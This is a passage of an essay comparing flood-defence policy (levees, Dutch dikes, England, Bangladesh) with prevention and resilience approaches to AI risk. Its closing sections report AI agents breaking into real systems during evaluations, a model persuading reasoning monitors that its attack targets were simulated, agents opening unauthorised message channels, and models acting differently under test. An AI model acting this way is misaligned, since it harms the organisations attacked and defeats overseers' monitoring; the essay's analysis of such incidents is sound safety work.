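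The levee effect also complicates Eijgenraam's calculation for the Dutch dikes, which assumed that the wealth behind them would grow regardless. If a higher dike attracts some of that new wealth, each round of building makes the next more worthwhile. Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality*, warn that this can lock a society into very high protection and very crowded floodplains.

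Builders can also anticipate what the government will do. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used floodplains as an example of this in 1977. A government may prefer that nobody builds on low land, but builders know it will protect houses once they are there, so they build.

In *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, Ouazad and Kahn (2025) model this problem for American cities. In their simulation, a policymaker who can make a binding long-term plan builds levees and then lets them slowly decay, because a promise of upkeep would draw more people into the floodplain. A policymaker who cannot commit to a plan builds a much larger system, and three to four times as many people move in. It would be too late for the Netherlands to let its dikes decay, because so many people already live behind them.

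### Do levees really attract people?

Governments tend to build levees where people already live or want to live, so finding more houses behind levees than elsewhere is weak evidence that levees attract housing. Better studies compare how protected and unprotected places change after levees are built.

*A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) found that new levees in the United States increased the rate of housing development by more than 50% compared with unprotected areas. The effect weakened over time but lasted for decades.

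An increase of that size is too small to cancel the benefit of a good levee. In the example above, the town would have added 1,000 houses without a levee, so it would add about 1,500 with one. Even at $150,000 per house, the average loss would be $3.75 million a year, compared with $10 million without the levee. The extra building would cancel the benefit only if the levee cut the chance of flooding by less than about half.

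Other American evidence is more mixed. Ouazad and Kahn followed neighbourhoods on both sides of levee boundaries from 1940 to 2010. House prices rose in the protected neighbourhoods after the 1936 law, but population density rose in some versions of the analysis and fell in others. *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience* (Bradt and Aldy, 2025) analysed repeat sales and found that a levee raises the value of protected homes by 3 to 4%. It lowers the value of nearby homes by 1 to 5%, because it pushes floodwater towards them.

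A levee can increase the flood risk to a house behind it even if nobody new moves in. The Sny Island levee on the Mississippi prevents about $51 million of damage a year, mainly to farming, according to UC Davis. But up to a third of the homes behind it face a higher risk than they would without it, because a breach is so destructive. The levee also raises the water at Hannibal, Missouri, by up to 2.4 metres.

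Levees can also weaken resilience by removing the requirement to buy flood insurance. People with federally backed mortgages in American flood zones must buy it, but not once the authorities certify that a levee protects the area. Longenecker (2019), in *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses*, found that levees in the cities studied were associated with more residential property at risk and, because of this rule, with greater vulnerability to flood losses.

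The most useful test of preparedness comes from the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, where the government built a levee along the right bank in the 1960s and none along the left. Ferdous and colleagues compared a protected rural area with an unprotected one, and a town behind a strong levee with a town behind a weaker one. Population grew faster where protection was better. When a record flood came in 2017, similar shares of the protected and unprotected land went under water, but death rates were higher where protection was better:

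| Area | Population | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Rural, protected | 111,000 | 3 |
| Rural, unprotected | 146,000 | 1 |
| Town, stronger levee | 160,000 | 2 |
| Town, weaker levee | 68,000 | 1 |

These rates amount to only about nine deaths in the four areas combined, so a single boat accident could have changed the result. People in the town with the weaker levee were also more likely to be able to read. Ferdous and colleagues advise caution. Their evidence is much stronger for population growth than for deaths.

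A worldwide analysis points the same way but is weaker evidence about the cause. *Mapping global floodplain development disparities highlights drivers underlying intensifying flood losses* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that between 2000 and 2020, economic output per square kilometre grew 4.5 times as fast in places protected against a 100-year flood or worse as in places not protected against even a 10-year flood. The paper attributes this to the levee effect, but the difference could also arise because places with fast-growing economies can afford better levees.

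*When risk reduction backfires* (Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito, 2026) reviewed 56 published case studies of levees and other protective measures. About 70% found conclusive evidence of the effect, and 5% found that it was absent or had been reduced. But 43% looked only at whether people and property had increased, not whether residents had become less careful. The reviewers argue that growth alone cannot prove the effect. Researchers may also be more likely to study places where they already suspect it.

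### Evidence that the effect is avoidable

People also move into flood zones for reasons unrelated to levees. Between 1985 and 2015 the world's settlements grew by 85%, but those in the most dangerous flood zones grew by 122%, according to *Rapid urban growth in flood zones*. Developing countries accounted for most of the recent growth, and many exposed places there have no engineered defences. Jobs, cheap land and access to water can attract people to these places anyway.

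Local rules can keep development out of floodplains. Miyuki Hino, a planning researcher quoted in Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024), said that Americans were building less in floodplains than people think and that avoiding it was feasible. But rules can also create a false sense of safety. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* found that 24% of the country's developed land is within 250 metres of the edge of the official flood zone, where a large flood can still reach.

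Remembering past floods can also keep people careful. In Brisbane, Australia, households downstream of a dam had lived through earlier floods, did not feel safe and continued to take precautions. More generally, communities that are frequently flooded learn to limit the harm, which researchers call the adaptation effect. Ferdous and colleagues report that this effect is weaker where protection is very strong, because people trust the levee instead.

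### England leaves much of the risk with households

In autumn 2000, after record rainfall, rivers flooded about 10,000 homes and businesses in England and Wales. The British government responded in 2004 with *Making Space for Water*, a consultation on flood policy for the next twenty years. It proposed managing each river as a whole, storing water on suitable land, keeping new building out of floodplains and making existing buildings more flood-resistant.

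In the summer of 2007, about 55,000 properties flooded, many because rain overwhelmed the drains, which river defences could not have prevented. An official review led to a 2010 law that made county and city councils responsible for managing this kind of local flooding. In 2020 the Environment Agency adopted a national strategy with resilience as its central goal, after its chair warned that the country could not keep building higher defences. The plan for the Thames estuary is part of the same policy.

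English authorities have the power to build defences but no general duty to do so, and residents have no legal right to a particular level of protection. The government fully funds only schemes with large enough benefits, so other communities must raise some of the money themselves. Much of the remaining risk therefore falls on households and their insurers.

Since 2016 a British scheme called Flood Re, funded by a levy on home insurers, has kept insurance affordable for homes that flood often. It excludes businesses, and it excludes homes built since 2009 so that cheap insurance doesn't encourage new building in dangerous places. Kydland and Prescott thought governments found this kind of commitment difficult. It will be harder in 2039, when the scheme is due to end and owners of older homes are supposed to pay prices that reflect their risk.

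England still spends heavily on conventional defences, but it has been more willing than the Netherlands to tell some people that the state will not keep the water out.

### Bangladesh decides against continuous embankments

Most of Bangladesh lies in the delta of the Ganges, Brahmaputra and Meghna rivers. About a fifth of the country floods in an ordinary year. Bengali has one word, *barsha*, for the normal monsoon season and its floods, and another, *bonna*, for a destructive flood.

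Levees had already led to one disaster in Bangladesh. In 1964 the authorities built them around the coastal village of Char Jabbar, and many people moved in. In November 1970 a cyclone sent water over the levees and killed about 6,000 people there, according to Ferdous and colleagues.

The floods of 1987 and 1988 led to a much larger plan. The 1988 flood covered about 60% of Bangladesh, and foreign governments offered help. In 1989 the World Bank agreed to coordinate a Flood Action Plan, a set of studies and pilot projects. One early proposal, backed by French engineers, was to build embankments along all the main rivers, at a cost of up to $10 billion.

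Supporters argued that the country could not develop while a flood could ruin its towns and harvests at any time. Critics, including Bangladeshi researchers and an American-funded study, replied that ordinary floods watered the rice, helped keep the soil fertile and let fish spread across the fields, where poor families caught much of their protein. Embankments would block the fish and trap rainwater behind them. The rivers also shift sideways, sometimes by hundreds of metres in a year, and would keep eroding the new embankments.

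The critics largely won, and by the mid-1990s the government and its donors had dropped the idea of continuous embankments, although they still protected towns and some farmland. Flood forecasts, warnings and shelters became more important.

Deaths per flooded square kilometre fell substantially between 1974 and 2017. In 2017 the Jamuna rose 22 centimetres above its previous record and 42% of Bangladesh flooded, but the authorities recorded 147 deaths. Ferdous and colleagues suggest better warnings, more education and experience of floods as likely reasons. This is good evidence that people can learn to survive floods, though it does not show how much of the improvement came from rejecting the embankments.

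However, people who survive a flood can still end up poor. The 2017 flood damaged about 700,000 houses and 600,000 hectares of crops. Along the Jamuna, 42% of people in the protected rural area had electricity in 2011, twice the share in the unprotected area. The levee may not have caused that difference, but protected areas had less damage in normal years and more investment. Bangladesh's decision against continuous embankments let rural families keep their fish and fertile fields but left them with most of the risk.

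### Why the Dutch case is unusual

All four countries changed course after a flood or a near miss, often to alternatives that had been proposed much earlier. Engineers had rejected floodways on the Mississippi long before the 1927 flood, and the Dutch had a plan for wider rivers before their near miss in 1995. None of the countries gave up its levees. *Levees and levies* (Fan, 2025) reports that about 21 million Americans and $2.85 trillion of property are behind levees today.

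The Dutch changed course after their dikes had held back high water, without a breach, and they responded by improving prevention. Their standards were already far stricter than American ones. Homeowners behind an American levee can generally stop buying compulsory flood insurance if the levee can withstand a flood with a 1 in 100 chance of occurring each year. Over 70 years, the chance of at least one larger flood is about 50%, compared with 5% under the old Dutch standard for the Rhine.

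The Netherlands also has fewer alternatives to dikes. A monsoon flood drains away by itself and leaves fish and moist soil. A flood in a deep Dutch polder would have no such benefits and would be hard to survive, because the polder would fill with metres of water that people would have to pump out. The main dikes fail so rarely that most Dutch people never get the practice at coping with floods that has helped people in Bangladesh.

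## What does the flood case offer those who expect AI risk to last?

Nobody expects the Rhine to stop flooding, but people who study advanced AI disagree about whether its danger will pass. If it will, it makes sense to put nearly all effort into getting through the dangerous years. Otherwise, societies need defences that they can keep paying for and improving.

### Will the danger end?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, thinks in terms of an acute risk period, a limited time of unusually high danger. MIRI (2024) expects developers to build systems smarter than humans soon. It thinks researchers are nowhere near solving the alignment problem, which is how to make such systems do what people want, and that rushing ahead would very likely cause human extinction.

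MIRI therefore wants an international agreement to halt progress towards such systems. The halt would end once researchers understand the systems far better and governments can keep them away from malicious or careless people. MIRI would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Until countries agree to a halt, it wants governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project.

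Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also describes a danger that can pass, but he thinks humanity has to go through it. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls the arrival of powerful AI a turbulent and inevitable rite of passage. He hopes that a grown-up civilisation that has dealt with the risks will emerge from it.

On the other view, dangerous capabilities keep arriving and spreading, so defence never ends. The best argument for this is about cost. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner points out that the most advanced AI systems get more expensive to train, while any fixed level of capability gets cheaper. An AI system that can help a novice make smallpox may at first require one of the world's largest computing clusters, but a few years later a good gaming computer may be enough.

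*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model that cost an estimated $4.6 million or more to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling at this rate, a capability that cost $100 million to create would cost $1 million after four years and $100,000 after six. A government that polices training runs above a set cost would have to lower that threshold tenfold every two years to keep covering the same capability.

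Both views could be right, because they largely concern different dangers. Toner writes about people misusing AI and says her argument does not cover AI systems taking over. The danger of a takeover might end while terrorists and criminals keep misusing AI indefinitely.

The acute view could also mean a long wait. MIRI's proposed halt would end when certain conditions are met, not on a set date, so governments might have to enforce it for decades. Enforcement would become harder as training got cheaper, unless the agreement also stopped the research that lowers its cost.

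### The case for resilience

Bernardi and colleagues want societies to adapt to AI, by which they mean reducing the harm it does without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. They describe three stages of harm at which society can intervene: someone uses an AI system dangerously, this causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows.

Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal its designs. The company can avoid the attack by making its staff's contact details hard to find. It can defend itself by training the staff and letting very few of them open sensitive files. And it can limit the damage by keeping false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer cannot trust the stolen designs. Bernardi and colleagues want governments and companies to repeatedly assess the risks, choose responses, and check whether these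 work. They call the capacity to do this "resilience".

In the Dutch terminology, only the false documents would count as resilience. The other measures make the theft less likely, so they are prevention. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists screening orders for synthetic DNA as a way to build resilience, although the screening is meant to stop an attacker from getting the material. Much of what AI researchers call resilience therefore prevents the harm in a different place, which makes it closer to widening a river than to building houses on mounds.

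Later work built on the paper. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposed a way to measure how well a society could cope with advanced AI, and *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) applied the idea to companies and to AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats resilience as one of the pillars of managing AI risk. Much less has been achieved in practice, and the International AI Safety Report describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested.

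The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic AI risk. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect people to stay in control of AI and its effects to take decades. They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, because it creates single points of failure. If thousands of applications depend on the same model, one flaw exposes them all, and the restriction fails if someone steals the model.

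Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups. Three of them should help whatever AI turns out to be, and include measures such as protecting the free press, hiring more technical experts into government, and setting up early warning systems. The fourth promotes competition and the open release of models, so that defenders everywhere can use them. They concede that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and recommend it only cautiously.

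Kapoor and Narayanan have since added an argument from history. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they recall that early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage and that teenagers could bring down major websites. People responded with better software, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that government help might have made it less painful.

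In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan announced a new research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence and say it must become central, with alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences. The 2025 essay had rejected scenarios of a sudden takeoff. In the new one, they still expect institutions to set the pace of change, but they also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research.

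In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson (2026) of the research institute RAND starts from accidents rather than misuse. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in some technical systems because their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and too fast for anyone to step in. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents a normal part of life. He advises companies to limit how fast agents can act and what they can access, and infrastructure operators to maintain ways of working without AI.

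He also argues that resilience could decide which country benefits most from AI. In his example, one country gets advanced AI first, and another gets it later but has 5% lower costs from accidents and disruption. The table adds hypothetical numbers to this example, with both countries gaining 100 a year from AI and the second starting five years after the first.

| Leader's yearly costs | Leader's yearly net gain | Follower's yearly net gain | When the follower's total is larger |
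|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | After 405 years |
| 60 | 40 | 43 | After 72 years |
| 98 | 2 | 6.9 | After 7 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | From the start |

A small advantage in resilience is enough to win this race only if accidents cancel out nearly all the benefits of AI. Jackson recognises that resilience matters more as the risk gets worse, but his illustration covers only cases where costs and benefits are almost equal. He sets human extinction aside and says his paper is not an argument against prevention.

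### What those who put prevention first reply

If MIRI is right, preparing for accidents and misuse does not address the main danger, and releasing powerful models openly makes it worse. Toner shares part of this concern. She writes that societies have often adapted to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people, and she is less confident that adapting to them would work.

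Some people also want permanent prevention of misuse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that the spread of AI systems skilled at hacking and virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. As Toner describes their plan, governments would track advanced chips, companies would guard their models against theft, and safeguards would stop the models from helping attackers. The argument for prevention is that a single biological attack could kill millions of people, and resilience cannot undo those deaths.

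Toner accepts the danger but thinks the restrictions can only delay it. She calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, during which defenders can stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines and fix software vulnerabilities. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen this buffer.

The buffer has to last at least as long as the defence takes to prepare, just as pumps have to be installed before Lake IJssel stops draining. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. Software companies can repair many flaws in that time, but a vaccine factory would have to exist already. Toner admits that she doesn't like the world's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years.

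A middle position is that resilience should supplement control of the technology. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on AI models that anyone can download, says that preparation must "reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern advanced AI.

Resilience can make prevention easier. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that AI safety has concentrated almost entirely on prevention and alignment. It recommends preparing society for an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, which might be necessary to contain an AI system that had escaped human control. A government would be more willing to use MIRI's off switch if hospitals could work without the data centres it shuts down. The Beerse Overlaat likewise depended on farmers who could cope with the water.

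None of these authors draws lessons from flood policy. Jackson compares AI accidents to fires, and Bernardi and colleagues compare adapting to AI with adapting to climate change. Kapoor and Narayanan come closest when they warn of greater damage "when the dam eventually breaks". But the Dutch experience is relevant to several disagreements among these authors.

### A single kind of defence may need endless raising

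Relying on nonproliferation to control dangerous AI capabilities that keep getting cheaper is like building ever higher dikes. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Governments could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise expect demands for government control to keep growing unless supporters of restrictions say where they would stop.

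The flood case closely matches restrictions on a fixed level of AI capability, and these may be harder to keep up than dikes. A growing economy can usually afford higher dikes, which work as well as the old ones did. The AI restrictions, by contrast, affect more people each year and stop fewer of them. The match is much weaker for limits on the most advanced systems, since few organisations can afford to build those.

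When the Dutch faced having to raise their dikes endlessly, they added another kind of prevention alongside them. The equivalent for AI would be to keep some restrictions and add barriers elsewhere, such as DNA screening, which can stop an attacker regardless of which model gave the instructions. This supports much of what Narayanan and Kapoor propose, but not dropping nonproliferation altogether.

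### Safety can invite greater exposure

AI could have its own levee effect if safer systems led people to depend on them for more important things. Suppose a new model fails a fifth as often as the old one, and power companies respond by giving it control of nine times as much equipment. The expected loss would then almost double.

There is good evidence that exposure is growing. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) reports that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. But this does not show that better safety caused the growth, because companies may be accepting more risk.

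Narayanan and Kapoor unintentionally describe how the effect could arise. They find that hospitals and other organisations are slow to use complex AI for high-stakes decisions, largely for safety reasons, and that a system has to prove reliable in less important work first. They consider this reassuring, but it also means that every gain in reliability lets organisations use AI where a failure would do more harm. Bernardi and colleagues add that institutions may feel pressure to rely on AI once it seems better than people on average, and that its work may then become too difficult for people to check.

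People could also become less prepared. Jackson warns that if engineers redesign a system so that it cannot run without AI, a failure will be extremely hard to deal with. He advises keeping manual alternatives, but these would cost money every year and rarely be used, so operators will be tempted to drop them after a few years without a failure.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is far weaker than for levees. Researchers could test it by comparing similar hospitals before and after a safety improvement. Even if the effect is real, the greater use of AI might be worth the added risk, just as living by a river can be worth the flood risk to families who want to live there.

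### Budgets and reviews that outlast public attention

Dutch water boards collect their own taxes, and the Delta Programme has a fund and a fixed schedule of reviews, so the work continues even when people aren't thinking about floods. AI resilience mostly lacks this kind of support. The largest sum so far has been promised by a private donor. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it. That is roughly what the Dutch expect to spend on strengthening their dikes until 2050. But unlike a water board, which has a duty to maintain its dikes, a foundation can change its priorities.

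Kapoor and Narayanan explain why governments have done so little to build resilience. It requires new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and the American federal government is bad at all three. Restricting a few companies by executive order is much easier, and it feels fair because it burdens those who create the risk. The Dutch also had many agencies to coordinate, but they had water boards long before they had a national plan.

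MIRI hopes to prepare laws and policies that governments could build on if a serious AI disaster alarmed them. This resembles Mosselman's advice to have plans ready for the next flood. Having a plan ready may get a policy adopted, but someone still has to pay for the policy ten years later. Standing budgets are therefore probably the most useful thing AI policy could copy from the Dutch.

The Delta Programme is reviewed every six years, but AI reviews would need to take place at least once a year, or whenever tests show that a model has gained a dangerous ability. If the cost of a fixed AI capability fell as fast as it did for GPT-3, it would fall a thousandfold in six years. Permanent institutions also don't guarantee action. Dutch officials knew of many weak dikes years before the flood of 1953.

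### Comparing prevention with resilience

The Dutch can weigh dikes against evacuation because the law limits each person's yearly chance of dying in a flood. The nearest counterpart for AI is the proposal in *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) to sort AI systems into categories by expected harm and decide in advance which measures each category requires.

A target for AI could work like the Dutch one. Suppose a government tolerated an average of ten deaths a year from AI-assisted biological attacks, and an attack would kill 100,000 people. The highest acceptable chance of an attack would then be 1 in 10,000 a year. If faster vaccines halved the deaths from an attack, that limit would rise to 1 in 5,000.

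The actual chance is hard to know. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI risk estimates have no sound basis, because there are too few similar past events and no precise models to calculate from, and forecasters often disagree by orders of magnitude. If one forecaster put the yearly chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the first would think the government was far from meeting either limit, and the second would think it easily met both. The vaccines would not change either forecaster's mind. Kind's estimates of the best Dutch flood standards were also uncertain, but much less so.

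The damage from an AI disaster may be easier to estimate than its likelihood. Carpenter (2026) notes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the American government already makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants the government to make them do the same for the most severe AI risks. This would give governments a common measure of harm even while they disagree about how likely it is.

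A government may be able to choose between two measures against a single threat without knowing how likely that threat is. Suppose DNA screening would halve the chance of an attack, and a vaccine programme at the same price would cut the deaths from an attack by a third. Screening would then reduce the average number of deaths more, whether the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The government would need to know the chance only to decide how much to spend.

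## Where does the comparison with AI break down?

Some outcomes that people fear from advanced AI, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control to machines, would leave nobody able to repair the damage. The Dutch, by contrast, can assume that people will survive a flood and can prepare for the next one. After the floods of 1926 and 1953, they closed the breaches, drained the land and moved back. A government that weighs DNA screening against vaccines makes the same assumption about a biological attack.

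### No second attempt

The most important difference between floods and AI is that a country can recover from a flood, while a loss caused by AI could be irrecoverable. This changes which risks are tolerable. With a standard of 1/1,250 a year, the Rhine should rise above its design level about eight times in 10,000 years. Even if each of those floods broke the dikes, the Netherlands could rebuild eight times. An irrecoverable loss can happen only once, so we have to judge the risk by the chance that it never happens.

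If the chance of such a loss is p every year, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% a year, that is 37% for a century (0.99¹⁰⁰) and about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand years. If the danger changes over time, the chance of survival is the product of each year's chance of survival. The table gives the results for five hypothetical dangers.

| Yearly chance of irrecoverable loss | Survival after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
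|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 1% at first, 0.5% after 100 years, 0.1% after 900 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 1% at first, halving every 50 years | 58% | 48% | 48% |
| 1% at first, halving every 20 years | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.01%, constant | 99% | 90% | 37% |

When the danger halves every 20 years, the yearly chances of loss never add up to more than about 0.29, which leaves about a 75% chance that the loss never happens. In the second row the danger also keeps falling, but so slowly that the yearly chances add up without limit, and the loss is almost certain eventually.

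The last row uses 1/10,000 a year, the strictest standard in the old Dutch law. That is a very high standard for a dike, but humanity would probably not last 10,000 years if it faced extinction at that rate. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term existential security for a state in which such risks are low and stay low. According to *What is existential security*, he requires the risk either to keep falling on average or to be extremely low and roughly stable, but it need not reach zero. Even a very low risk makes catastrophe practically certain if it stays the same for long enough, so a permanent hazard of this kind is bearable only if people keep reducing it.

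The Dutch also have a reason to keep reducing the chance of floods, but it is less pressing. In Eijgenraam's calculation for Central Holland, growing wealth meant that the highest acceptable chance of flooding should halve about every 35 years. A danger that began at 1% a year and fell at that pace would leave about a 60% chance of permanent survival. But if the Dutch fall behind schedule, they pay for more flood damage and can still catch up. Van Dantzig knowingly left irrecoverable losses out of his formula.

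One reply is that few disasters are irrecoverable. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay criticising the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that a nuclear war might kill most people but would probably leave survivors, who could last a very long time even if civilisation collapsed. The reply also applies to many AI harms, including most misuse. But the essay makes an exception for artificial superintelligence, so the reply does not cover the outcome MIRI fears most.

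### Can a time of high danger end?

Some people who think the present danger is high expect it to fall soon to a very low level and stay there, which philosophers call the time of perils hypothesis. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) extended a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to examine how much depends on this hypothesis. He found the seemingly paradoxical result that believing the risk is high tends to weaken the case for reducing it.

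Suppose, for example, that every century humanity survives is equally valuable, and each century brings a 20% chance of extinction. The expected number of future centuries is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. Removing all the danger from this century alone would raise the number to 5. If the chance were 1% per century, the number would rise from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, because if the later danger stays high, people or their descendants soon lose whatever they save now.

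The result changes if the danger ends. If the risk is 20% in this century and 0.1% in each later one, making this century safe raises the expected number of centuries from 800 to 1,000, which makes it worth 200 times as much as in the first example. Thorstad considers this "time of perils" hypothesis questionable, so he doubts that a high present risk makes reducing it overwhelmingly important.

His critics answer that safety can improve faster than danger grows. In the forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one commenter describes a growth model in which research on safety technologies makes the risk fall exponentially. If it falls fast enough, humanity has a good chance of lasting. The table above depends on the same condition, but neither the table nor the model shows that real safety research will reduce risk that quickly.

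Another commenter, under *The discount rate is not zero*, argues that nobody has to be sure that the danger will end. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the yearly risk stays at 1% and a 50% chance that it soon falls to one in a million. Humanity's chance of surviving a thousand years is then about 50%, because it almost certainly dies out in the first case and almost certainly survives in the second. Averaging the two rates to 0.5% a year would wrongly put that chance below 1%.

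This argument is a good reason to take the possibility of lasting safety seriously, but a weaker reason to expect it. The commenter thinks a stable, safe state is more likely than not, and gives the example of AI police systems that enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Such a system might prevent wars, but it would also give someone, or something, a great deal of power that nobody could take back.

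Given the survival arithmetic, people who expect to manage AI risk indefinitely still need it to fall steeply, much as those who expect an acute risk period do. The two groups differ mainly about how much work it will take to keep the risk low afterwards. Dutch institutions have maintained flood protection for centuries, which is useful evidence on that question, but the Dutch have never had to reduce a danger fast enough to avoid losing everything.

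### No frequency curve

Wemelsfelder had fifty years of tide readings and extrapolated less than a metre beyond the highest one. AI has caused no global catastrophe, so researchers have no comparable record to extrapolate from.

We can learn very little about the danger from a short quiet period. Suppose people have used dangerous AI for four years without a catastrophe. If the yearly chance of one were 53%, four quiet years would still happen about 5% of the time, so the usual statistical test would rule out only yearly chances above 53%. After a quiet century, it would rule out yearly chances above 3%. For extinction, the record is no help, because anyone alive to look back will find it has never happened.

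A model's capabilities are harder to monitor than a river's level, which engineers can watch rise before it overflows. The capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Unlike a river at a gauge, a model can also behave differently when its input looks like a test.

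Small incidents could supply some of the missing data. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet and found six, or about 1 in 23,500, in which they had broken into real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). A longer record of this kind would help researchers see which behaviours are common and whether they are becoming rarer.

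A record of AI incidents would not work like Wemelsfelder's record, because the source of the danger changes with each new model. When Anthropic recreated one incident as a simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible for the incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30%, so a forecast based on the older model would have badly overstated their rate. Also, a record flood is an ordinary flood with more water, but no known rule connects a small break-in to a global catastrophe.

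Estimates of catastrophic AI risk can differ a hundredfold or more. Flood experts have also had trouble with their numbers, but their highest official figure for the Rhine's design flow was only a fifth above the lowest.

### AI is built by choice

People cannot get rid of the Rhine, but they can decide not to build a dangerous machine. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently forbid the development and deployment of superintelligent AI, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. The bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek agreements with other countries. It has not become law.

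The definition of superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would be hard to apply. It covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Current models already outperform most people at many tasks, so a court might decide that the first part applies to products people use every day. The second part is closer to what the sponsors fear, but regulators could have trouble testing for that ability safely.

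Critics can object that no ban would hold. Toner's argument about falling costs applies here too, because each year more companies and countries can afford any given capability. A national ban would leave foreign developers free to continue, and an international ban would need inspectors in places that might not admit them. If careful developers obeyed a ban that later failed, the least careful developer might build the first superintelligent system.

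This objection is serious, but it is stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay. Toner's argument is about capabilities that already exist, and superintelligence does not yet exist. Its first version would probably need a very large computing centre, which would be easier to find than a small one running a later copy. A ban that lasted only 20 years could also help a great deal if people used the time well. Suppose the annual risk would otherwise start at 1% and halve every 20 years. If safety research during the delay lowered the starting risk to 0.5%, the chance of permanent survival would rise from about 75% to 86%.

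Flood risk is also partly a choice. The Dutch cannot stop the river, but they could leave the polders. They stay because retreating from a place like North Holland would cost many times as much as protecting it, and because people want to live there. Governments that let companies build advanced AI similarly accept danger in return for benefits, but that danger also falls on people in other countries who have not agreed to it.

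### An opponent that adapts

Water presses on a whole dike at once, so it breaks through at the weakest spot, but it does not adapt to defences as people who misuse AI do. They step up their efforts when safeguards improve, and they try another route when the first fails. For example, criminals who lose access to one company's model can turn to another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include hacking, fraud and biological misuse.

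AI systems can also search for weak points without a criminal instructing them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, AI agents in the company's tests used one of its internal services to exchange unauthorised messages. OpenAI rebuilt the service for other reasons, which wiped the messages, but within days the agents had found another way to communicate.

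Adaptation matters most when several safeguards share a weakness. Three independent safeguards that each miss 1 in 10 dangerous actions would together miss only 1 in 1,000. If the same trick gets past all three, they still miss 1 in 10. In one real case, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that the systems it was attacking were simulated. When Anthropic later tested monitors that read the model's reasoning, the monitors accepted the same argument and missed the attack.

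Dike sections can fail together too, since a long period of high water soaks them all. But an AI system might mislead the people who test it, a problem engineers don't have when they test soil. The people who design AI safeguards also have to keep changing them and sometimes keep them secret, so a fixed standard like 1/1,250 would soon lose its meaning.

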